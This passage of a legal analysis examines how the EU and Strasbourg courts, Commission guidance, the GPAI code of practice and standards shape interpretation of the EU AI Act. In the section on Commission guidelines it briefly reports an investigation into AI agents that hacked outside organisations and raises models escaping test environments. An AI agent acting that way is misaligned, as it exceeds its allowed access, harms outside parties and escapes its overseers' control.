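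Both AI instruments also exclude some research. The Act excludes most pre-market work, as well as systems and models that serve only scientific research and development, although testing in real-world conditions can bring a product back within its scope. The Convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The ECHR has no research exclusion. If a company tested an unreleased model on hospital records without a proper legal basis, a patient could complain to the ECtHR that the state had failed to protect her privacy. EU data protection law could also apply, so the CJEU might have to consider the same test even though the AI Act did not cover it.

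### Autonomy of EU law

Article 52(3) of the EU Charter ties many Charter rights to the ECHR, but the CJEU has a reason to keep its interpretations separate. Under the principle of the autonomy of EU law, no outside court may give binding interpretations of EU law. The CJEU bases this principle on the EU treaties, which created a legal order with its own institutions and made the CJEU responsible for keeping the law uniform. If another court could bind the EU to a reading of the AI Act, the CJEU could no longer guarantee that the Act meant the same thing throughout the EU.

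The CJEU also enforces this principle against member states. Ireland had taken the United Kingdom to an international tribunal over pollution from the Sellafield nuclear site, relying on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In *Commission v Ireland* (2006), the CJEU held that Ireland had breached EU law by doing so, because the EU was a party to the convention and the provisions at issue had become part of EU law.

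Autonomy allows the CJEU to depart from the ECtHR, but the court does not always do so. In 2014, the CJEU relied on autonomy when it rejected a draft agreement for the EU to join the ECHR. The official explanations to the Charter also state that Article 52(3) must not adversely affect the autonomy of EU law or of the CJEU. In *J.N.* (2016), on the detention of an asylum seeker in the Netherlands, the CJEU said that it had to judge the validity of the EU rule solely by the Charter, but it then examined the ECtHR's case law and found no inconsistency.

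The two courts also have no procedure for putting questions to each other. Eeckhout (2015) describes preliminary references as a formal dialogue between the CJEU and national courts. The ECtHR cannot make them because it is not a court of a member state. Under Protocol 16 to the ECHR, the highest courts of participating states can ask the ECtHR for a non-binding advisory opinion, but the CJEU cannot. A national supreme court could ask both courts about the same AI system and receive incompatible answers.

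To find out what the AI Act requires, the ECtHR has to rely on existing judgments and on what the parties and interveners, such as the European Commission, tell it. A misunderstanding could last until a suitable new case reached one of the courts.

Courts can still influence each other without a formal procedure. Eeckhout notes that pressure from the German and Italian constitutional courts helped create the EU's system of rights protection, and suggests that this informal dialogue may have mattered more than preliminary references. In 2011, the presidents of the CJEU and the ECtHR issued a joint statement supporting parallel interpretation of the Charter and the ECHR.

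### Different aims and the same result

The main weakness in the case for divergence is that laws with different aims often lead to the same result. A recruitment tool that rejects women because of their sex is both a defective product and a threat to equality. The 1995 Data Protection Directive also rested on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, yet the CJEU used the directive to protect privacy strongly.

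In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the CJEU annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The court held that the EU could not use its internal-market power for a measure that did not genuinely improve the market. But it added that once a measure does so, the protection of public health can be a decisive factor in its content. By the same reasoning, the court could give full weight to fundamental rights when it interprets the AI Act.

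A better test would be a case where protecting someone's rights meant restricting the market. Presno Linera and Meuwese note that an early draft of the AI Convention required states to be able to ban harmful AI systems. They argue that EU members would have found this hard to comply with because the AI Act fully harmonises the list of banned practices. The final Convention only requires parties to assess the need for a ban, but the ECHR already binds every EU member state and could create the same problem.

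For example, a child might die after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and the ECtHR might hold that the state violated the right to life by allowing children to use such products. The state might then ban companion chatbots for under-16s. A provider whose chatbot meets all the AI Act's requirements could challenge the ban, and the national court could ask the CJEU whether the Act permits it.

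Such a direct conflict would be unusual. The ECtHR normally gives states some room to decide how to comply with the ECHR (the "margin of appreciation"), so the state might be able to choose a measure that EU law allows. The AI Act also lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, subject to review by the Commission. This provision would only help if the chatbot was high-risk.

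If the ECtHR had left no real alternative to a ban, the CJEU would have to decide how much weight to give uniform market rules when they conflict with the ECHR. It could rely on the Charter's right to life to interpret the Act as permitting the ban. If it held that the Act prevented the ban, the state could not comply with both judgments, and the provider would not know whether it could lawfully offer its chatbot to children in that state.

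## The case for having no final arbiter, and the objections to it

A state caught between contradictory judgments of the CJEU and the ECtHR has no higher court to resolve the conflict. Constitutional pluralists think this can be an advantage. They argue that several courts can each claim the last word without one ranking above the others, and that the risk of a clash makes each court more careful. They developed this view mainly for disputes between the CJEU and national constitutional courts, which have clashed more openly than the two European courts. National judges would also be central to a conflict between the CJEU and the ECtHR, because they would have to choose which judgment to follow.

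### Why courts might restrain themselves

Since *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the CJEU has held that EU law takes precedence over national law, and it later made clear that this includes national constitutions. National courts apply EU law in nearly every case, but many say they do so because their own constitution permits it, within limits they themselves interpret.

In *Beyond the Sovereign State* (1993), the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that both positions could be right, each within its own legal order. He later gave international law a larger role as a common framework for resolving conflicts. According to *Who's Afraid of Radical Pluralism*, he changed his view mainly because he worried about political stability.

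Poiares Maduro, in *Three Claims of Constitutional Pluralism*, distinguishes what courts do from what they should do. He argues that in practice nobody has settled who has final authority, and courts adapt to each other to avoid conflict. A national court may say that it applies only its own constitution while interpreting that constitution to accommodate EU law.

He also thinks the question should stay open, because EU and national constitutions correct each other's faults. National parliaments tend to overlook people abroad who are affected by their decisions, and EU law obliges them to take those people into account. National constitutions guard against the abuse of power by the EU. For this to work, each court has to interpret its own law in a way that keeps the whole European system coherent. Poiares Maduro thinks such rules can develop from the courts' own practice, without an authority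 above them.

Pluralists expect the CJEU and national constitutional courts to show restraint because each has something to lose. The CJEU has no police force and depends on national judges to apply its rulings, so it has reason to avoid a ruling that a constitutional court might refuse to follow. A constitutional court that refuses exposes its state to financial penalties, and courts in other states may copy it and disregard EU rules that benefit that state's citizens. A credible threat to refuse may also push the CJEU to protect rights better.

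Krisch, in *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, wants no common framework. He argues that an open relationship between legal orders is easier to adapt as society changes and gives weaker groups more ways to challenge decisions. He also thinks this openness suits a world in which no level of government has the best claim to decide. National parliaments exclude many of the people their laws affect, while global bodies are too remote for much democratic participation. He admits that flexibility can have bad results when powerful actors show little goodwill, and that a pluralist structure does not by itself help the weak.

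Kumm and Ferreres Comella (2004), in *The Future of Constitutional Conflict in the European Union*, would allow far fewer refusals. Under their proposal, national courts could set EU law aside only when it conflicts with a specific constitutional rule that requires no real value judgment to apply, such as Greece's commitment to a public monopoly on higher education. A court that disagreed with the CJEU about an abstract right, such as property or free speech, could say so but would still have to apply EU law until the legislature amended the constitution. They also suggest that the national court explain the problem to the CJEU in a preliminary reference before refusing. They were writing about a planned EU constitution that French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005, but the present EU treaties contain a similar duty to respect national identity.

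### The *Solange* cases

The best-known example of a threat that seemed to work began when a German company lost a deposit of about 17,000 marks because it had exported less maize meal than its licence covered. The company argued that the European Community's deposit rules violated its rights under the German constitution. In 1970, the CJEU ruled that no national constitution could affect the validity of Community law, but that the CJEU would protect fundamental rights as general principles of that law.

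The German Federal Constitutional Court was not satisfied, and in *Solange I* (1974) it held that it would review Community rules against German constitutional rights as long as (*solange*) the Community had no catalogue of rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched Germany's. It then found that the deposit rules did not violate those rights. In *Solange II* (1986), a case about mushroom imports, the court reversed the condition and held that it would no longer carry out such reviews as long as the CJEU generally protected rights to an essentially equivalent standard.

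So the threat ended without German courts setting aside any Community rule. The CJEU had first recognised fundamental rights in 1969, so the pressure from national courts that Eeckhout describes more likely sped up the EU's protection of rights than started it. The German court also withdrew its threat without getting the binding catalogue of rights it had asked for, since the EU Charter became binding only in 2009.

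The ECtHR's presumption of equivalent protection follows a similar logic. *Europe's political constitution* (Somek and Paar, 2023) calls this way of relating to a supranational authority "conditional deference."

### *Kadi* and *Al-Dulimi*

The CJEU has itself declined to defer to a legal order that claims priority. Under the UN Charter, states' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties. In 2001, a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

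In *Kadi* (2008), the CJEU held that EU courts must fully review EU measures for compliance with fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council resolution. It annulled the asset-freezing regulation as far as it concerned Kadi but left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes. The EU then listed him again. In 2009, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and in 2012 it removed Kadi. In 2013, the CJEU confirmed that the EU had not produced enough evidence against him.

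*Al-Dulimi v Switzerland* (2016) raised a similar problem at the ECtHR. The UN had identified Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, and Switzerland had frozen his assets and was planning to confiscate them. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court checked only that his name was on the UN list. The ECtHR held that the UN resolution did not clearly exclude judicial review, so Swiss courts should have been able to check that the listing was not arbitrary. It found that Switzerland had violated Al-Dulimi's right to a fair hearing.

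The two European courts therefore both insisted on judicial review, but the CJEU required a full review and the ECtHR only a check for arbitrariness. A full review would satisfy both courts, so the difference is one of strictness. *Kadi* also supports the pluralists' claim that resistance can improve protection, although several governments had also been pressing the UN for reform. The case is somewhat awkward for the CJEU, which relied on the autonomy of the EU legal order against the UN but does not let national courts rely on the autonomy of their own legal orders against the EU. The CJEU's best defence is that people can challenge EU measures before a court, whereas Kadi had no court to go to at the UN.

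### *Melloni* and *Taricco*

*Melloni* (2013) is an example of a case in which a national court gave way to the CJEU. An Italian court had convicted Stefano Melloni of bankruptcy fraud in his absence, although lawyers he had appointed defended him. Italy asked Spain to surrender him under a European arrest warrant. The Spanish Constitutional Court's case law allowed surrender in such cases only if the person could have the conviction reviewed in Italy. The Spanish court asked the CJEU whether it could keep this condition, given that Article 53 of the EU Charter protects rights recognised in national constitutions.

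The CJEU said no, because EU legislation already set out exactly when a state could refuse to surrender someone convicted in his absence. National courts may apply higher standards only if this does not compromise the Charter's level of protection or the "primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law". The CJEU also noted that the EU rules were consistent with the ECtHR's case law on trials in a defendant's absence. According to *Polemical Spirit of European Constitutional Law*, the Spanish court followed the ruling in February 2014, reversing its own case law, though its reasoning was ambiguous. Dialogue between the courts had therefore reduced protection in Spain.

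In *Taricco* (2015), a national court got much further. Italian prosecutors had accused Ivo Taricco and others of VAT fraud, but the time limit for prosecution would probably expire before a final judgment. Part of VAT revenue goes to the EU, and the CJEU held that Italian judges had to disregard such time limits if they prevented effective punishment in a significant number of serious cases.

The Italian Constitutional Court asked the CJEU to reconsider *Taricco* and signalled that it might otherwise refuse to apply the ruling. In Italy, time limits on prosecution are part of the criminal law itself, so people must be able to know them when they act, and a judge cannot extend them afterwards. In *M.A.S.* (2017), the CJEU held that Italian judges did not have to disregard the time limits if this would make the criminal law uncertain or retroactive. It based the exception on a principle that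 both the EU Charter and the ECHR protect, and noted that the EU had not yet harmonised these time limits when the alleged offences took place. In 2018, the Italian court declared that the *Taricco* rule did not apply in Italy at all.

*Taricco* is probably the pluralists' best example. The Italian court explained its objection before acting on it, and the CJEU changed its position without giving up the precedence of EU law.

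### Refusals in Denmark and Germany

A national court can still refuse to follow the CJEU's ruling after making a preliminary reference. Ajos, a Danish company, dismissed a 60-year-old employee and denied him a severance allowance under a statute that excluded workers entitled to a pension from their employer. The CJEU had already found in 2010 that this exclusion discriminated against older workers. In 2016, it told the Danish Supreme Court to interpret the statute in line with EU law or, if that was impossible, to disregard it.

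The Danish court did neither. It held that the statute was too clear to reinterpret and that Denmark's act of accession did not make an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination binding between private parties. The practical damage was limited because Denmark had changed the statute in 2015 and the Commission did not take the country to court. But the refusal improved no one's rights, and the employee's heirs lost the allowance.

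The German Federal Constitutional Court went further in 2020. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly issued by governments. Some German citizens argued that the ECB had moved from monetary policy into economic policy, which is mainly for the member states. In *Weiss* (2018), the CJEU held that the programme was within the ECB's powers.

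The German court found the CJEU's reasoning incomprehensible because it did not require the European Central Bank (ECB) to weigh the programme's monetary aims against its economic effects, for instance on savers. The German court therefore declared the judgment beyond the CJEU's powers (ultra vires) and not binding in Germany. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate.

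The European Central Bank supplied documents, and the German parliament and government said they were satisfied. In 2021, the German court rejected applications to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that year but dropped them in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to avoid a repetition.

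*Constitutional pluralism* (2017) reports that some scholars declared constitutional pluralism dead after the German court in 2016 accepted the CJEU's ruling on an earlier bond programme. The PSPP judgment showed that this was premature. *Against Bidimensional Supremacy in EU Constitutionalism* treats the judgment as a specifically German problem rather than a product of the EU's structure, but the Danish refusal four years earlier makes that view harder to accept.

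### Poland's ruling and the CJEU's answer

The dispute with Poland was about the independence of its judges. The Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and changed the rules for appointing and disciplining judges. In April 2020, the CJEU ordered Poland to stop a new disciplinary chamber from hearing cases against judges. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal held in July 2021 that such orders exceeded the EU's powers. In October 2021, it ruled in case K 3/21, brought by the prime minister, that parts of the EU treaties, as the CJEU interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. Among other things, it held that Polish courts could not review whether judges had been lawfully appointed.

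The Commission sued Poland, and in December 2025 the CJEU ruled for the Commission on every point (C-448/23). According to the court's press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), Poland cannot rely on its constitutional identity to avoid the EU's shared values, such as judicial independence. A national court that doubts whether the EU has acted within its powers, or doubts the CJEU's own interpretation of EU law, may raise those doubts only by asking the CJEU.

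The CJEU rejected both constitutional identity and ultra vires review as grounds for overriding EU law (Wahl 2026, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*). Germany's Constitutional Court has long claimed the power to review EU law on both grounds, so the ruling matters beyond Poland.

The CJEU also held that the Polish Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. The ECtHR, which the Tribunal was also defying, had reached a similar conclusion in *Xero Flor v Poland* (2021). It found a violation of the ECHR because one of the irregularly elected judges had sat on a panel of the Tribunal.

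The Tribunal rejected the EU court's ruling, saying it rested on the false premise that EU law has primacy over Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025). But Poland had elected a new government in 2023, and Polskie Radio's *EU court ruling reignites row over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) reported that the justice minister accepted the ruling and said it obliged the state to change the Tribunal.

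### Can governments exploit the theory?

Critics had predicted a case like K 3/21. Kelemen and Pech, in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism*, call the theory an "abnormally dangerous product" and argue that its defenders should recall it. Their main evidence is a 2018 white paper in which the Polish government defended its changes to the courts. The government wrote that the EU's legal system was based on constitutional pluralism, and cited both MacCormick and the German Federal Constitutional Court. Hungary's Constitutional Court claimed in 2016 that it could review EU measures against the country's "self-identity". A 2018 amendment then obliged every state body to protect this identity but did not define it.

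Kelemen and Pech argue that these governments were only taking the idea to its logical conclusion. If a respected court can refuse to apply EU law because of its constitution, a court under a government's control can make the same claim. They also cite legal scholar Federico Fabbrini, who argues that refusals violate the equality of the member states because some could "pick and choose" obligations that still bind the others. Under the AI Act, a developer in one country might then face a duty from which a court in another had exempted its competitors.

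Halmai (2022) reports Kelemen's view that a state whose constitution conflicts with EU law has only three acceptable options: amend the constitution, negotiate an exemption or leave the EU. Eleftheriadis (2023) criticises pluralism on different grounds, using K 3/21 to argue that it is self-defeating to see EU law as a separate legal system beside national law or to place it above national law.

Pluralists reply that their theory requires more of courts than claiming the last word. Poiares Maduro warned in 2008, as an adviser to the CJEU, that states could misuse their constitutions to avoid EU law. Under his ground rules, courts must take each other's claims seriously, which the Polish Tribunal did not do. Avbelj, in *Constitutional Pluralism and Authoritarianism* (2020), argues that the criticism fails because it rests on a truncated and exclusively positivist understanding, one that looks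 only at formal legal rules and authority. Bobić, in *Constitutional Pluralism Is Not Dead*, relies on an "auto-correct function" in how the CJEU and national courts interact.

*Taricco* fits Bobić's account well, and *Solange* fits it reasonably well. In the PSPP dispute, though, governments, parliaments and central banks did most of the repair. The critics are also right that the theory gives governments useful language. Poland's then prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, praised the PSPP judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history.

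It is less clear that a strict hierarchy would have stopped him. The CJEU had claimed primacy for more than fifty years before K 3/21, and the Polish government was also breaking its own constitution, which no theory of pluralism permits. An election did more to change Poland's position than any legal argument. Pluralism is therefore a poor defence against a government that has taken control of its courts, but in Poland the CJEU's claim to the last word did little better.

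### Which disputes the AI Act could cause

In the disputes that ended in adjustment (*Solange*, *Kadi* and *Taricco*), the judges were polite, and the objecting court wanted better protection for a right, which the other side could provide without giving up its own authority. In *Ajos* and the PSPP case, the national court denied that the CJEU had the power to rule as it had, so the CJEU had little left to offer. In Poland, the CJEU was demanding the judicial independence that the government was trying to reduce.

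A dispute over police use of AI could easily belong with *Taricco*. In 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court found that two German states had given their police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically. The AI Act need not conflict with such a ruling, because recital 63 says that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. If a conflict did arise, terms such as "significant risk" would give the CJEU room to accommodate the national court. It could do so more easily if the right was also in the ECHR and the ECtHR had already ruled on it, as with the ban on retroactive criminal law in *M.A.S.*

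*Melloni* is the closer precedent where the AI Act sets uniform rules for placing a product on the market. If a constitutional court held that recruitment tools needed approval from a national authority before sale, the CJEU would probably rule that the Act already sets the conditions for sale. The constitutional court would then have to accept that ruling or openly refuse to follow it.

National courts are most likely to openly refuse to follow the CJEU where the EU's powers are in dispute. If the CJEU held that the AI Act covers a tool that an intelligence agency shares with the ordinary police, a constitutional court could reject the ruling as ultra vires because it intrudes on national security, much as the German court rejected *Weiss*. The government would have good reason to support its court, and governments have already resisted the CJEU's limits on data retention.

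National courts have much less influence under the frontier duties. The German court could put pressure on the European Central Bank because Germany's central bank was buying the bonds, but national authorities play almost no part in enforcing Article 55. They help to collect unpaid fines, but under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the CJEU can suspend enforcement. A frontier developer therefore can't count on a constitutional court to win concessions from the CJEU on its behalf.

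Even successful bargaining is slow. The Italian court's final ruling came two years and eight months after the *Taricco* judgment, and *Solange II* came more than twelve years after *Solange I*. A developer that releases several models a year would have to decide how to comply long before the courts had finished adjusting to each other.

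## The case that guidance and standards matter more than courts

Until a court interprets the AI Act, developers that have to comply with it will rely mainly on guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards. Once companies and regulators have built their routines around these, differences in how the CJEU and the ECtHR would read the same duties may matter little.

In *Non-judicial interpretation of AI regulation*, Meuwese expects authoritative rulings from the highest courts to be "years away", as they were with the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. In the meantime, others must turn the AI Act's broad requirements into something companies can follow. She proposes to study how they do this at several "interpretative sites": training courses on the Act, the Dutch regulatory sandbox (where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision), the Dutch interior ministry's framework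 for government algorithms, and civil society groups' "algoprudential" work (a play on "jurisprudence").

Such sites probably matter most to organisations that use AI or build applications. Frontier developers will focus more on the European Commission, which issues guidance on their duties and enforces those duties.

### Commission guidelines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities and sets no size threshold, but the Commission added one in its guidelines of July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also say that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. These two figures largely determine which companies have duties under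 the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, though neither is in the Act.

The Commission's guidelines restrict the Commission but do not bind the courts, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), on fines for a cartel in heating pipes, the CJEU held that the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer that follows the guidelines is therefore fairly safe from a fine and has no reason to go to court. A mistaken reading of the Act could last for years because nobody with the power to challenge it wants to.

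The Commission can also be slow. The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May (Lehtmets, 2026).

The Commission also has to interpret the Act when it investigates. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The Act's text leaves open whether it covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and this case raises that question. Other laboratories will probably treat the Commission's answer as the rule unless OpenAI or Anthropic challenges it.

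### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is far more detailed than the Act about what frontier developers should do. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

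The code makes several vague duties specific. For example, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The drafters also set priorities by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not on this list. A signatory must consider whether its model endangers them, but must assess that risk only if it identifies it as systemic. A court might have given rights more prominence, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions them alongside public health and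 safety.

Some commitments go beyond what Article 55 spells out. Commitment 8, for example, requires providers to allocate responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret this commitment by considering the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, much as the CJEU would with a statute. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist, so a compliance officer may never need a court judgment on the subject.

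The code has legal effects even though it is not law. The Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine, and will probably also judge companies that have not signed against it.

### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards have more legal force than the code. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and their technical committees draft it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

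The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk systems, so it gives frontier developers no presumption that they meet Article 55.

The process gives private organisations considerable influence over public law. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, but most human rights groups cannot. Committees used to specifying tests for machinery must now also deal with risks to equality and privacy. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development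 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Guidance from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe has much less machinery for issuing guidance and standards. The AI Convention's Conference of the Parties cannot meet as a treaty body until the Convention is in force, and its recommendations on interpretation will not be binding. They could still influence judges, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that recommendations adopted by consensus could be relevant to interpreting the whaling convention, but gave little weight to those that Japan had not supported.

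For now, the main guidance is HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. An organisation using HUDERIA goes through four stages:

- It analyses the system's context, including where and how people will use it, to identify possible risks and decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary.
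- It consults the people whom the system may affect.
- It assesses each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, how far anyone could reverse it, and its probability.
- It plans measures to prevent or reduce the harm and to give people access to remedies.

HUDERIA is voluntary, and parties to the Convention can choose another method. It also differs from the code of practice, which focuses on a model's most dangerous capabilities. Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot that wrongly tells a few disabled people that they cannot claim support. An assessor using HUDERIA could rate this a serious harm, while the developer of the underlying model could reasonably decide it was not a systemic risk. The two legal orders can therefore develop different ideas of risk without a judgment from either court.

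### How long the courts take

Preliminary references took an average of 16.9 months in 2025, according to the CJEU's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). That figure excludes the national proceedings before and after the reference.

| Procedure or interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Urgent preliminary reference (2025 average) | 3.4 months |
| Ordinary preliminary reference (2025 average) | 16.9 months |
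| Case at the General Court (2025 average) | 16 months |
| Appeal from the General Court (2025 average) | 15.1 months |
| ECtHR case, after national remedies | about 3 years (the court's general aim) |
| Time between Anthropic's Claude Opus releases, May to November 2025 | about 3 months |

At average speed, a developer's challenge to a Commission decision would take about 31 months to go through both EU courts. The General Court's average counts 404 nearly identical cases as one. Major cases can take much longer. Google waited almost four years for the General Court's judgment on its Android fine.

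The figure for urgent references comes from the CJEU's *Judicial activities*, which gives asylum and child abduction as examples of cases that need a quick answer. Questions about Article 55 would rarely qualify. The CJEU received requests for faster treatment in 88 cases in 2025, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. It used the urgent procedure in four and the similar expedited procedure in three.

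The ECtHR usually takes longer. Its first judgment on facial recognition, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), came nearly four years after the applicant's arrest, although the Russian courts had finished with his case in 2019.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate, a developer would release five more models in the time the CJEU takes to answer one ordinary question.

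A copyright dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot is a good example. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complained about answers the chatbot gave in 2023, and a Budapest court sent questions to the CJEU in April 2025. Advocate General Szpunar gave the CJEU non-binding advice 19 months later (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he analysed them anyway. Google has replaced the models behind those answers several times since 2023.

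### The first references on the AI Act

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has already asked the CJEU about the AI Act in two disputes, neither involving frontier models. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI.

In C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86 of the AI Act (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In November 2024, the court hearing the case sent the CJEU 17 questions (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). One is whether a judge can demand the source code and the algorithm behind the bills.

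The reference was unlikely to produce an answer on the AI Act because Article 86 did not yet apply and phone billing is not one of the Act's listed high-risk areas. In July 2025, the Sofia court made a second reference in the same dispute. The CJEU dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not provided enough information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described the first reference, C-806/24, as awaiting a decision. However, courts seldom make a second reference while waiting for an answer to the first, so the CJEU may have disposed of C-806/24 before the second reference.

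In C-245/25, a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, an expert witness used software that simulates a road accident from data he entered, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asked the EU's top court whether such software is high-risk and whether the expert's own checks provide enough human oversight. It also asked whether it could refer questions about provisions that did not yet apply. The case was still pending in August 2026.

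The Act classes AI as high-risk if a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, is meant to use it to help research facts or apply the law. An expert's accident software seems to fall outside that description. But the EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points to *SCHUFA* (2023), where the CJEU held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on its score. If the CJEU took the same approach here, the software could be high-risk because the judge relies heavily on its results. Providers of many other tools that only support a human decision would then have to reconsider their classification, regardless of the Commission's guidelines.

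### How courts can undo settled practice

The CJEU has overturned well-established arrangements before. In 2000, the Commission decided that American companies following the Safe Harbour privacy principles protected personal data adequately. More than 4,000 companies relied on this decision to transfer data from Europe. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers. In *Schrems I* (2015), the CJEU declared the Commission's decision invalid, with immediate effect.

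The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the CJEU invalidated that too in *Schrems II* (2020). Companies could still use standard contract terms for transfers, but only if these gave adequate protection in practice. In 2023, the Irish authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data under such terms.

Those Commission decisions were legally binding, unlike the AI guidelines and the code of practice, and the CJEU still struck them down. A developer that has organised its testing around the code could likewise find that the CJEU thinks Article 55 requires more than the code does. It would probably avoid a fine for its past conduct, because fines require intention or negligence and the Commission had found the code adequate. But it might have to change its procedures quickly.

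The CJEU can also interpret harmonised standards. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder had used crushed rock that damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such rock. The CJEU held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it, because it gave effect to EU legislation under the Commission's supervision. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock met the terms implied in the contract of sale.

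In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free access to standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The CJEU held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to know the law that protects them. The same reasoning should apply to AI standards, and free access will make it easier for outsiders to find weaknesses in them and challenge them.

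However, the *Schrems* cases also support the argument for guidance. The Commission's view of American privacy protection prevailed for 15 years the first time and four years the second. Schrems could complain to a national authority and then challenge its decision in a national court. A critic of the code cannot follow the same route, because national authorities do not enforce Article 55.

Claims for damages may also bring Article 55 before the CJEU. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A national judge hearing such a claim might need to know whether Article 55 is one of those requirements and whether following the code is enough to meet it. The CJEU could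 then have to answer even if neither the Commission nor the developer wanted a ruling.

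## How the two courts have ruled on surveillance and personal data

The CJEU and the ECtHR have both ruled many times on surveillance, a field close to AI. They have decided when states may collect communications data in bulk, search it by machine and store it. These judgments are the best available test of the claim that the two courts interpret shared rights alike.

### How often the courts cite each other

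One way to look for agreement is to count citations. De Búrca's *After the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2013) covers 122 CJEU judgments that mentioned the Charter in its first three years as binding law. The CJEU referred to the ECHR in 18 of them and to ECtHR case law in 10. It approved the ECtHR's reasoning in all 10, although in one it found that the ECtHR's judgment did not apply to the facts. The advocates general who advise the CJEU cited ECtHR case law in 19.

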